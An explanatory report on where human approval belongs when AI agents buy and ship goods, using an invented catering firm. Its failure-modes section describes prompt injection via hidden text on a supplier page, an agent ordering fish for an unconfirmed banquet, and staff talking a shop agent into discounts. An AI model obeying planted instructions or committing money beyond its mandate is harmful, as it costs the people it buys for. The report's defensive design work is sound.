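# Human approval in AI agent workflows that buy and ship physical goods

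## How an agent buys goods and has them delivered

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over several steps using software tools such as a supplier's website or a payment service. An agent that buys goods can take a request, compare suppliers, fill a basket, pay for it and book a courier. A person may confirm every step or none. The developers of AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, point out that payment systems developed on the assumption that a human presses the "buy" button. When software presses it, the seller can't tell from the click alone that anybody wanted the goods.

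The user's role in a purchase varies a lot. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026), a law firm's overview, describes the most common arrangement as assisted buying, in which the software finds and compares products and the user approves the purchase before any money moves. Semi-agentic systems buy on their own once conditions set by the user are met, such as a low enough price. Autonomous agents are given a goal and work out the purchases themselves.

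AI agents still buy little. By early November 2026, the delivery company DoorDash had received a few hundred orders in total from other companies' agents, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026); in 2025 it made about three million deliveries a day. Shoppers spent about $20 million through agents using Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Stripe had processed $40 billion over the same days a year earlier. The much larger figure of $75.8 billion that Salesforce predicted for Cyber Week, given in Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, is for sales that AI influenced in some way, so it may well include purchases by shoppers who asked a chatbot for advice and then bought the product themselves.

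Business buying is at a similarly early stage. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for a company, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop whose agent buys advertising. DoorDash has published an interface that lets chatbots place orders for business customers.

### From a line of text to an order

The example throughout is an invented catering firm. Its agent books the couriers and places about 100 supplier orders a week, ranging from $20 of napkins to $2,400 of chilled fish.

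The language model inside that agent can only produce text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains how that text leads to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. When the model needs a tool, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software reads the call, carries out the operation and sends the result back to the model. The agent repeats this loop of calls and results until the task is done.

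For the fish, the call might name a tool called "place order" and specify the fishmonger, 80 kg of salmon and delivery on Friday at seven. The order is placed only when the firm's software passes the call to the fishmonger's system and that system accepts it. Payments and courier bookings work the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, lists both looking up the weather and refunding a lost order as things a tool might do. Both use the same mechanism, though only the refund moves money.

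The natural place for a checkpoint is between the call and its execution, where the workflow stops until a person, or a designated reviewer, approves or refuses the next action. Whether a firm can put one there depends on how the developer built the loop and on the tool. Anthropic offers a component that executes calls automatically, and its *Handle tool calls* directs developers who want control over execution to handle the calls themselves. A firm can easily stop every call to a "place order" tool. But an agent that operates a web browser buys by clicking on a page, and the same tool handles hundreds of harmless clicks, so the software has to work out which click makes the purchase.

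### The chain from request to refund

Ten steps lie between the chef's wish for salmon and the end of the matter. For the fish order they look like this.

| Step | Who acts | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The chef asks, the agent interprets | The chef's message and the agent's log |
| Choice of supplier | The agent | Search results in the agent's log |
| Basket and terms | The agent proposes items, the fishmonger sets price and terms | A checkout session on the fishmonger's system |
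| Payment authorisation | The payment provider and the card's bank | A hold on the card |
| Payment capture | The fishmonger, through the payment provider | A charge on the card |
| Dispatch | The fishmonger | A "shipped" entry with a tracking number |
| Carriage | The courier | Tracking entries and the courier's own paperwork |
| Handover | The courier and whoever opens the kitchen door | A "delivered" entry, often a signature or photo |
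| Receipt | Kitchen staff, who weigh and inspect | A delivery check, if anyone writes one |
| Return or refund | The firm complains, the fishmonger pays or declines | A refund or credit entry on the order |

Protocols, which are agreed message formats between different companies' systems, now cover parts of this chain. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from Stripe and OpenAI, handles the checkout. AP2 adds signed proof of what the user authorised, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) includes a format for reporting what happens to the order after checkout. A small fishmonger may use none of these and take orders through a web form. The steps are then the same, but the records are less complete.

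The record of a purchase has the least detail at the start. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the agent draw up the purchase documents after it determines what the user wants, but does not specify how it determines this. If the agent misreads the chef's message, the error can be traced only in the agent's own log. Sellers also decide whether to let agents in, so the agent may be unable to use the site with the best price. Digiday reported that Amazon shut out Muse, Meta's personal agent, while Walmart plans to admit it on Walmart's terms.

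From the basket onwards, the agent relies on the seller's system for the details of the order. The agent sends item codes, quantities and an address. The seller's system returns prices, tax, delivery options, a total and a status such as "ready for payment", in the format set out in Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*. ACP's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* has sellers return the whole basket with every response, so the agent never has to guess the total. A final call completes the session, processes the payment and creates the order. AP2 ties the user's consent to this exact basket. The seller signs the basket, and the agent obtains a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, and on what conditions. The purchase mandate contains a short fingerprint computed from the basket's contents, so if anyone later changes the quantity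 or price, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Payment authorisation is the bank's agreement to reserve the money, and is separate from a person at the catering firm agreeing to the purchase. In ACP's *Architecture*, the payment provider issues a token, a stand-in for the card number, with limits on the amount, currency, merchant and expiry date. At the payments company Adyen, the token works once, and submitting it triggers the authorisation. A person's approval also doesn't complete the order. With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves each purchase and the merchant must still confirm it, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026).

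Capture is the step in which the seller takes the reserved money. A hold on an online card payment usually lasts seven days, or just under five for Visa payments that the merchant initiates, according to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*. If the seller captures nothing in that time, the bank releases the funds. Some payment methods, including American bank transfers over the ACH network, have no separate hold. In the online-shop software WooCommerce, agents' orders go straight to capture unless the seller has switched on manual capture in Stripe's own dashboard, even if the shop's plugin is set to capture later, according to WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*. A supplier who sells to the caterer on account delivers the fish first and sends the invoice afterwards.

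Meanwhile, the seller's order system typically reserves stock when the order comes in and marks the order fulfilled once it has confirmation of shipment or pickup, as *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes. UCP's *Order Capability* specifies a log of delivery events that the seller can add to but not delete from. "Shipped" means that the carrier has the parcel, and later entries record transit, a failed delivery attempt or delivery. But the log belongs to the seller. If the catering firm's agent booked the courier itself, that booking was a separate purchase with its own price and terms, and the courier's tracking is better evidence of where the fish is.

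"Delivered" in such a log may mean only that a box was left at the front door. Receipt is a separate event, in which someone in the kitchen opens the box, weighs the salmon, checks that it is still cold and compares it with the order. (AP2 also uses "receipt" for the seller's signed reply to a mandate, which is unrelated to this inspection.) *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) observes that neither ACP nor AP2 specifies whether the product on the screen corresponds to the product in the box. Every signature in the chain can therefore be valid when the wrong fish is delivered, and only the person who checks the fish in the kitchen can discover the error.

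UCP's order record lists returns, refunds and credits as adjustments, with negative amounts for money returned to the buyer. Such adjustments are routine for food orders. In one of UCP's worked examples, a buyer orders 2.00 lb of bananas, the picker weighs out 1.90 lb, and the seller records a credit of eight cents. On a $2,400 fish order, the same five percent shortfall would mean a $120 credit. An agent can check for these credits through Shopify's *Order MCP*, which returns the current items, delivery events and adjustments for an order placed through that agent.

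### Four ways for an order to go wrong

The simplest failure is a mistaken order. For example, the chef wants the salmon this Friday, but the agent orders it for the following Friday. A manager can catch the error by comparing the basket with the chef's message, but not by checking the total alone, because the supplier, quantity and price are all correct.

An order can also match the request exactly and still be a bad deal. Suppose the agent buys the right 80 kg of fish for the right day, but the seller takes full payment at once and gives no credit for short weight. If two boxes are missing, the kitchen has still paid for them. Comparing the basket with the request won't reveal this problem, so the reviewer has to read the terms or know what other fishmongers offer.

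An agent overreaches when it goes beyond the task it was given. For example, the chef asks what 80 kg of salmon would cost for a banquet that the client hasn't confirmed, and the agent orders the fish. The price and terms may be good, but no person decided to buy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, identifies this as the risk of letting an agent always buy when it finds a good match.

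A seller or a customer can also manipulate the agent. For example, a napkin seller could hide a sentence in its product page telling AI agents that caterers must order by the pallet for hygiene reasons, and an agent that reads the page while comparing prices might then order a pallet. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Signed mandates don't prevent it. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* cites an adversarial test of AP2 by Debi and colleagues, in which the signatures protected the execution of the purchase, but the injected text influenced the agent's reasoning before anything was signed. Customers can use plain persuasion, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its employees talked a shopkeeping agent into giving them discounts and free goods.

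An outside observer can't tell whether the pallet of napkins arrived because the agent misread its instructions or because the supplier was dishonest. The firm needs to know which before it responds, because clearer instructions to the agent would fix a misreading but do little about a dishonest supplier.

### Before, during and after

Approval is a form of oversight that takes place before the agent acts. The order waits until someone with authority allows that one stated action, and if nobody answers, the agent buys nothing. This protects the firm from buying food for a banquet that hasn't been confirmed, but it also means that the fish for a wedding could go unordered because a manager's phone is switched off.

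Unlike approval, monitoring lets an order go through unless a person or an automated check stops it. Whoever or whatever is watching must be alert and have enough time to stop the order while doing so still helps. Monitoring can catch patterns that approval of single orders tends to miss, such as eight $90 orders in one afternoon from a supplier the firm has never used, each of which may look fine on its own. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues for this kind of continuous assessment of an agent's behaviour, on the ground that checking identity and credentials is not enough.

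An audit happens too late to save the dinner, but if the records exist, the catering firm can use it to recover money, establish which of the four failures occurred and change the rules for next week. *TessPay* (2026) attributes unclear accountability in agent purchases to the lack of an audit mechanism that covers the whole transaction. AP2 partly provides one, since its mandates and the signed replies to them can together show, in a dispute, what the user and each company saw. The specification doesn't cover how long those documents are kept or how to retrieve them. They don't include the chef's original message, so the firm has to keep that itself, along with the agent's log. Earp-Thomas advises companies to be able to show what the agent was permitted to do, what it did and what transaction resulted.

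Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, Fortune reported. That is little work for a household that occasionally buys a pair of shoes, but in a kitchen that places 100 orders a week, staff would still do much of the purchasing if the agent asked about every order. If it never asked, it would eventually make a mistake, such as buying salmon for a banquet that nobody had booked. The business therefore has to decide at which steps the agent should stop and ask, how much it may spend or commit without asking, and how it should ask so that someone reads the question properly and still answers before the van has to leave.

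## Which steps are hard to undo, and where approval belongs

The catering firm can undo almost every step of the fish order for a while, though doing so costs more as Friday approaches. Developers often sort an agent's actions into reversible and irreversible ones, but for purchases it is easier to treat reversibility as an amount. That amount is the money and time the firm would need, at a given moment, to get back to where it would have been without the step, plus anything it can't get back at all.

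A refund may not be enough to undo a mistaken food order. If the agent orders the salmon for the wrong Friday and the fishmonger gives a full refund, the firm gets its $2,400 back but still has no main course for the wedding. It then has to pay whatever another supplier charges at short notice, and it may lose the client.

Suppose the fishmonger allows free cancellation until noon on Thursday. The napkin seller allows it until the warehouse packs the box, and accepts returns for 30 days if the buyer pays the postage. With these invented terms and roughly guessed prices, undoing the two orders looks like this.

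| Point reached | Undoing the fish order ($2,400) | Undoing the napkin order ($20) |
|---|---|---|
| Basket filled | Delete it, free | Delete it, free |
| Payment on hold | The hold lapses within about a week, or the seller releases it sooner | The same |
| Seller has accepted | Free until noon on Thursday, then only if the fishmonger agrees | Free for an hour or two, until packing |
| Payment captured | A refund, which takes days to arrive | A refund, which takes days to arrive |
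| Dispatched | The fishmonger may recall the van and resell the fish, for perhaps $1,000 | Wait for delivery, then return |
| Delivered in good condition | No return; the kitchen freezes or resells it and recovers perhaps $800 | Return by post for $9, about a week |
| Left in the warm | Nothing to recover, and the firm must buy more fish | Napkins don't spoil |

The cost of undoing the fish order jumps at noon on Thursday and again if the fish gets warm. Undoing the napkin order never becomes expensive. In practice, though, nobody would spend $9 and 15 minutes to recover $20, so the firm would keep the napkins and use them next month. The napkin order is therefore nearly final once the warehouse packs it, but it still doesn't warrant a manager's attention.

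Undoing an order also requires more people to cooperate as the order progresses. The firm can empty a basket by itself, but once the fishmonger has accepted the order, the firm needs the fishmonger's consent to cancel it. After dispatch, somebody has to reach the driver.

### Deadlines, risk and paperwork

In American law, an order is usually an offer to buy, which the buyer can withdraw until the seller accepts it. Section 2-206 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind the sales law of nearly every state, lets a seller accept an order for prompt shipment by promising to ship or by shipping. An online shop may do this within a second of the agent's call, before anyone has read the log. After that, cancellation depends on the seller's terms. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but it doesn't cover business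 buyers, such as caterers, and it exempts goods that spoil quickly.

Carriers also set deadlines. A parcel that misses the last evening collection leaves a day later, which hardly matters for napkins but ruins the plan for the salmon. Once the carrier has the parcel, the buyer may be unable to stop it. The U.S. Postal Service, for example, sells an intercept service for parcels that are not yet out for delivery, but only the sender or the sender's representative can request it, so the catering firm would have to persuade its supplier to do so.

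Goods can also be lost in transit through nobody's fault, for example when a van crashes. Under section 2-509 of the Code, the delivery terms determine who bears this risk of loss. If the seller only has to ship the goods, the risk passes to the buyer when the seller hands them to the carrier. If the seller has to deliver them to a particular place, the risk passes when the carrier offers them there. On shipping-only terms, then, the caterer could have to pay for salmon that never arrives. Buyer and seller can agree on something else, but they have to do so before the crash, so whoever approves the order should see the delivery terms.

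A wrong address gets harder and more expensive to correct as an order progresses. Suppose the agent sends fish to a kitchen the firm moved out of last year. Correcting the address costs nothing before the fishmonger prints the label. Afterwards it takes a phone call and perhaps a fee, and by lunchtime the fish has been sitting outside an empty building since seven. A seller who ships to the address on the order has normally done what the contract required. If the courier misreads a correct label instead, the firm still goes without its fish but has a claim against somebody.

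Importing goods requires a declaration to the government, which the seller can't cancel. Suppose the agent finds cheaper smoked salmon in Canada. Under section 1484 of the US customs statute, the importer of record, who is often the buyer, must use reasonable care in declaring what the goods are and what they are worth. Section 1592 allows penalties even for negligent false statements, and hiring a customs broker doesn't relieve the importer of its responsibility. The importer can correct some errors for up to 300 days after entry, or for less time if US Customs settles the duty early, but the salmon may spoil sooner. The Food and Drug Administration also requires notice at least two hours before imported food arrives by road and four hours before it arrives by air, and food that arrives without notice can be held at the border.

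"Delivered duty paid" (DDP) on a quote means the seller clears the goods through customs and pays the duty. The buyer handles import clearance under every other standard term on the International Chamber of Commerce's list. An agent that compares only prices will miss this difference, so the cheaper salmon may leave the firm legally responsible for import clearance without anyone there knowing.

Dangerous goods create a similar problem even when the order is very cheap. When the firm buys butane cartridges for its buffet burners, the supplier handles the shipping rules. But if the agent books a $15 parcel to return the leftover cartridges, the firm becomes the shipper. Federal hazardous-materials regulations then make it responsible for classifying, packing and labelling them correctly, and for training the employees who do so. If the agent ticks "no dangerous goods" on the booking form,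 it makes a false statement in the firm's name, and the courier may load the box onto a plane. For alcohol deliveries in the United States, UPS and FedEx require the signature of an adult aged 21 or over, so someone must be there to sign even if a manager has approved the delivery by phone.

### One supervisor, many deliveries

Once the goods have left, there is little to approve, and oversight mostly means watching and stepping in. In August 2025, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It is a rare case in which a regulator has spelled out what this kind of oversight requires of a person who oversees many deliveries at once. The final version has been under White House review since July 10, 2026, and the FAA has until December 7 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline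 for Part 108 Rule*. The final text could differ from the proposal, although a senior transportation official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said it would stay very close.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two supervisory roles in the proposal. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and staff training, while flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate. According to the preamble, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), this is because the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe.

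The proposed Part 108 rule sets no single limit on how many drones one coordinator may watch. An operator must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary (Nilsson, 2025). According to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, the manufacturer's manual has to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. A delivery company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, could have up to 100 aircraft, but that limit applies to its whole fleet rather than to each coordinator. Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the model they oversee and could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 a week.

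People also set limits before any drone takes off. The FAA would have to approve the area, and the operator would have to state the area's boundaries and roughly how many flights it plans each day. Permits generally exclude hazardous materials, so the butane would have to go by road. Afterwards, the operator would have to keep a record of every flight, including the names of the staff assigned to it.

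The rule exists to protect people on the ground and other aircraft, and its numbers don't apply to delivery vans, but its emergency standard makes sense for the caterer. On an ordinary Friday, one dispatcher can easily follow six vans. If a refrigeration unit fails while another van is stuck at a locked loading dock, that dispatcher has two urgent problems and perhaps half an hour to solve both. The firm should base its limit on how many deliveries one person can oversee in that situation. It should also remember that a drone coordinator can still intervene in a flight in progress, whereas a dispatcher who discovers on Friday that the agent ordered trout instead of salmon can no longer change the order.

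### Asking before an irreversible action

Most opportunities to prevent a loss come before dispatch, so the agent's software needs a way to recognise the steps where it should stop. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. The system of the same name is a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files while a person watches.

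For its "action guard", the developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it requires the user's approval, while scrolling never is and goes ahead without it. Clicking a button might be irreversible, because the button could open a menu or place an order. In these cases, a second language model determines whether a person must approve, based on the proposed action and the task history.

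Besides irreversible actions, the instructions to that model call for approval of any action that could have real-world safety consequences, take complex steps to undo, or significantly affect outsiders. For example, clicking a button that makes a purchase needs approval, but typing a harmless search query doesn't. When unsure, the model is to require approval.

Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions, and one of their tasks was to order a Hawaiian pizza. Six of them thought approval was unnecessary for adding items to the cart, which they saw as low risk. Some participants wanted the approval step at payment. This is weak evidence about how often people want to be asked, because the sample was small and the opinions came from interviews. It is consistent with the table above, in which emptying a basket is free.

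A cheap order with severe consequences is a harder test. Suppose a wedding guest has a serious nut allergy and the chef asks for nut-free pesto. The shop has run out, so the agent picks an $11 tub that contains cashews. A rule based on price would let this through. Magentic-UI's guard should stop it because the agent is about to click a purchase button. But it should stop the napkins for the same reason, and the manager would face the same kind of yes-or-no decision about both. The judging model may well have the allergy in its history, but its instructions restrict its answer to "yes" or "no", so it can't include a warning about the cashews, and the manager could still approve the pesto.

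The firm can deal with this by flagging certain goods whatever they cost, such as food for a guest with an allergy, and by having the agent show any difference between the chef's request and the basket. An approver is much less likely to accept "Chef asked for nut-free, this contains cashews" by accident than "Pesto, $11".

Now suppose the chef asks the agent to look into fish for a banquet that might take place in June. The agent requests a quote, asks the fishmonger to set aside 80 kg, sends the delivery address, and replies that Friday works. The agent never writes "we order". Yet under section 2-204 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the parties' conduct can be enough to make a contract, even if nobody can say when they made it. So there may be no single irreversible step at which to require approval.

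Magentic-UI would do fairly well here in one sense, because sending an email is on its list of examples that need approval and the judging model sees the history along with the latest message. But it could still request approval for four harmless-looking emails one at a time without flagging their combined effect, because all its criteria apply to the proposed action alone. A better safeguard would be a running total of what the firm would owe if every supplier treated the latest message as a yes. The agent could update this total after each message and stop when it first rises above zero, or above some small amount.

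The guard fails completely in a variant of this case. The fishmonger reserves the salmon free of charge until noon on Thursday and bills for it after that. The firm becomes committed at noon without the agent doing anything, so the guard has no action to inspect, and only a timer would catch the commitment.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system in 24 adversarial scenarios, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions to leak the private keys a user's computer uses to log in to other machines. In many scenarios, the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user's approval. None of the 24 involved buying anything, so the results don't show how reliably the guard would recognize a purchase button on a supplier's website.

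### Why early mistakes deserve an early check

If an agent stops for approval only at the purchase button, the manager may be left with a basket containing a mistake made twenty minutes earlier. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should pause during a long task to minimize the total time the person spends on it.

In an initial study of eight people supervising existing agents, seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants typically went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

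The model puts a time on each part of this routine. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ F(m) · [D(m) + K + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes. P is the probability that every step since i is correct. If they are all correct, only V(j) remains, which is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first mistake could have occurred, and F(m) is the probability that it occurred there. If it did, the person spends D(m) finding the mistake and K explaining the correction, the agent spends R(m) redoing steps m to j, and V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step onwards. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks that give the lowest total.

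Each check takes time, but with fewer checks it takes longer to find an error and redo the work. The less reliable the steps are, the more often checking is worthwhile. In the paper's worked example, the five steps succeed 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent of the time, and every activity takes one unit of time. Once the person has verified step 1, the program places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

The researchers tested the model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents at three tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Every participant did each task both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The shopping task had eight steps. The model used an assumed success rate of 87.5 percent for each, so an agent would get all eight right only about a third of the time. The error in the shopping task was based on a real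 failure, in which an agent didn't replace an out-of-stock item.

Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent. They cut shopping time by 17 percent, or about 48 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Each check also took 38 percent less time on average, since people had only the latest steps to review.

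Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors, where intermediate checks cut task time by about 29 percent. The checks saved about 2 percent when the error came in the middle of the task, and made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late. An early mistake spoils the steps that build on it, so a person who finds it at the end has to search a long history, and the agent has to redo almost everything. A late mistake leaves little to redo, and by then the person has already spent time on checks that found nothing.

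For the caterer, this supports a check soon after the agent interprets the chef's message. If the agent picks the wrong Friday, it will look for suppliers with stock, fill a basket and choose a courier for the wrong day. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents present a plan for review before they start, because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. Magentic-UI does this, and its test users often edited the plan to add preferences the agent couldn't have known.

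The percentages don't transfer to shipped goods, though, because the model counted only time and an agent could always redo a step. Redoing a shopping step took 20 seconds, whether the mistake was early or late, and no payment or shipment had to be reversed. With the salmon, a mistake in the quantity might be the last error before the order, and fixing it would take seconds on Wednesday but cost hundreds of dollars on Friday. Checking for that late error would then be worth the time, contrary to the finding that such checks waste it. Zhou and colleagues recognise this gap. They propose adding money and risk to the model, and studying checkpoints that would be mandatory for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

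The participants were also sitting at the screen, while a kitchen manager may take two hours to answer a message. Six of their seven trials contained an error, far more than a manager would see from any agent the firm was willing to keep. Both differences probably mean that fewer checks on routine orders are worthwhile.

### Checkpoints for the catering firm

The salmon order needs one check early, where a misreading would carry into later steps, and another just before the order becomes much harder to undo. For the early check, the agent repeats the request to the chef in one line: 80 kg of salmon, Friday the 12th at seven, for the Harper wedding, which the client has confirmed. The chef is the right person to ask because only the chef knows what the message meant. The check takes ten seconds, and a mistake found at this stage can be corrected for free. It would catch both the wrong Friday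 and the banquet that nobody has booked.

The main checkpoint comes immediately before the software sends the "place order" call to the fishmonger. By then the supplier, price, quantity, address and terms are settled, and the firm can still back out for free. The manager should see the cancellation deadline, who bears the risk during delivery, and anything in the basket that differs from the chef's request. If the manager approved any earlier, the order might still change afterwards. The firm can't put the checkpoint later, at payment capture, because the fishmonger controls that step.

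The same approval can cover the courier, because neither booking is any use without the other. The agent should then make the more easily cancelled booking first. If the courier allows free cancellation until the evening before, the agent books the van and then orders the fish. If the fishmonger has run out of salmon, the firm can cancel the van at no charge.

The agent should track when each reservation expires and ask for a decision before then. If it has asked the fishmonger to hold fish until noon on Thursday, it should ask on Thursday morning, early enough for someone to decide. If an order gets a new address, a substitute product or a larger quantity after approval, the agent should send it back to the manager, because the approval was for a different order.

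Some orders should wait for approval whatever they cost. These include food for guests with allergies, anything for which the firm would be the importer, and any parcel of dangerous goods that the firm itself sends. Someone who knows the rules should approve the last two, which in a small firm may mean phoning a customs broker or the courier. A first order from an unknown supplier should probably wait for approval too. Magentic-UI similarly has a list of permitted websites, and its browsing agent needs the user's approval to visit any others.

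Searching, comparing and filling baskets need no approval. The agent can order the napkins under a standing permission, a rule that lets it take a class of actions without asking each time. The rule might cover non-perishable goods from known suppliers, delivered to the firm's own address, up to a modest spending limit. The right limit depends on how often the agent errs and what a manager's time costs.

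The last check takes place when the salmon arrives at the kitchen on Friday, and a person with a thermometer and a scale has to do it. The FDA's Food Code, the model for most state food rules, requires refrigerated fish to be at 41°F (5°C) or below on arrival. Section 2-602 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires a buyer rejecting goods to do so within a reasonable time and tell the seller promptly, which for fresh salmon probably means the same morning. The person receiving the fish therefore needs a copy of the approved order and the authority to send the fish back without phoning the manager first.

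## Approving each purchase or approving an instruction in advance

The catering firm cooks lunch for an office client every Friday, and its agent buys 30 kg of salmon for about $900. The manager can approve the agent's filled basket on Wednesday, or sign an instruction on Monday that lets the agent buy any basket that meets certain conditions. By signing the instruction, the manager gives a standing permission rather than approving one specific purchase, and the agent then decides which purchase fits it.

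A manager who approves the purchase itself on Wednesday knows the price, the seller and the terms. Approving an instruction on Monday means imagining what the agent might find, and the manager probably won't think of everything. The advantage is that nobody has to answer a message on Wednesday, which helps if the fishmonger sets prices at five in the morning.

### Approving each purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

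OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026. It pays for purchases made by the company's personal agents, called dots, and is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

Suppose a manager uses ChatGPT Wallet to buy salmon. The manager adds a card once through a secure form, so the number never appears in the chat, according to BusinessToday's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. The agent finds the fish and prepares the checkout. The manager then sees the merchant, items, total and selected card, and approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

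According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the card network waits for this approval before issuing the card's substitute token, which has its own security code and expiration date. The agent uses the token at the fishmonger's normal checkout and passes on the delivery address. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent nor the fishmonger learns its number. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

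The agent gets the payment token only after approval, so it can't pay from the wallet without approval. If hidden text on a napkin seller's page leads the agent to order a pallet of napkins, the order still has to appear on the manager's screen before the seller gets any money from the wallet. But this protects only payments from the wallet. If the firm buys from the fishmonger on account, an agent with access to that account could commit the firm to $900 of salmon without using the wallet.

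The list shown to the user also omits the delivery date, the cancellation deadline and who bears the risk in transit, although a seller may put some of this in the item description. A manager could check every line and still approve salmon for delivery on the wrong Friday. The fingerprint is good evidence that the phone's owner agreed to the purchase, but not that the owner read the request. How carefully people read such requests can be tested, and at least one experiment has compared case-by-case approval with standing rules.

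An approved purchase can still fail. Online shops' fraud software may misclassify an agent's purchase as an attack, and Help Net Security reports that this can lead to a declined payment or a cancelled order. If the fishmonger's system cancels the salmon order on Thursday afternoon, the kitchen won't get its salmon. The agent should therefore wait for the seller's confirmation and alert someone if it doesn't come.

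News reports disagreed about whether Wallet users can set spending limits. BusinessToday lists spending limits and permission for some recurring purchases among the available controls. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*, describes the limits as a plan. Users would set spending limits, purchase categories or time periods and approve purchases in advance, with stronger safeguards than today's. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects this "eventually", and Hindustan Times states that the controls are not part of the initial rollout. At launch, then, users have to approve every purchase.

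The best argument for approving each purchase is that people decide with the facts in front of them. If the fishmonger runs out of salmon and offers trout, the manager will see the trout in the basket and doesn't need to have foreseen the change. A careless approval also affects only one order, whereas a mistake in a standing instruction can repeat every week until somebody notices.

Approving each purchase also takes very little effort for people who rarely buy through an agent, which is nearly everyone at present. According to Dellinger, Uber received about 500 Uber Eats orders from agents in the last week of October. Dellinger also cites an American Bankers Association survey in which 77 percent of respondents were concerned about letting an AI tool make payments or carry out other financial transactions for them. People with that concern may well prefer to confirm each purchase, at least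 until they have used an agent for a while.

### Approving an instruction with AP2

At one minute each, approving the caterer's 100 weekly orders would take an hour and forty minutes, and some orders would wait much longer than a minute for an answer. Many of these approvals would repeat the same decision. If the manager always wants 30 kg of salmon from a known fishmonger for less than $1,000, it may be better to decide that once, at a quiet time, than to glance at a phone every week during lunch service. Software can then apply the decision the same way each time, at any hour.

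The fishmonger and the bank can't see what the manager decided on Monday, so they need evidence that a person authorised this agent to make this kind of purchase. In AP2, that evidence consists of two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy the goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

Each mandate has a closed form and an open form. A closed mandate contains the fingerprint of one finished basket. An open mandate contains constraints that a future basket or payment has to meet. It also names the agent's public key, which anyone can use to check digital signatures the agent makes with its secret private key. This prevents another agent from using the mandate.

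| Mandate | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user | The seller |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The seller |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user | The credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the network and the seller's payment processor |

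The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. Any of these companies can delegate its checks to another, so a small fishmonger could leave them to its payment processor. In some cases, AP2 accepts, in place of the user's signature, one from an agent provider that the verifier trusts. The outcome of a dispute would then depend partly on the agent provider's assurance that the user agreed.

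When the user is present, the fishmonger's system sends the agent a signed basket, and the agent drafts both closed mandates. It passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user what they are about to sign. No language model may run this screen, since a faulty or manipulated model could show one thing and have the user sign another. After the user signs, the credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential. The agent sends this credential and the Checkout Mandate to the fishmonger. The fishmonger's system confirms that the basket is the one it created, and then the payment goes ahead.

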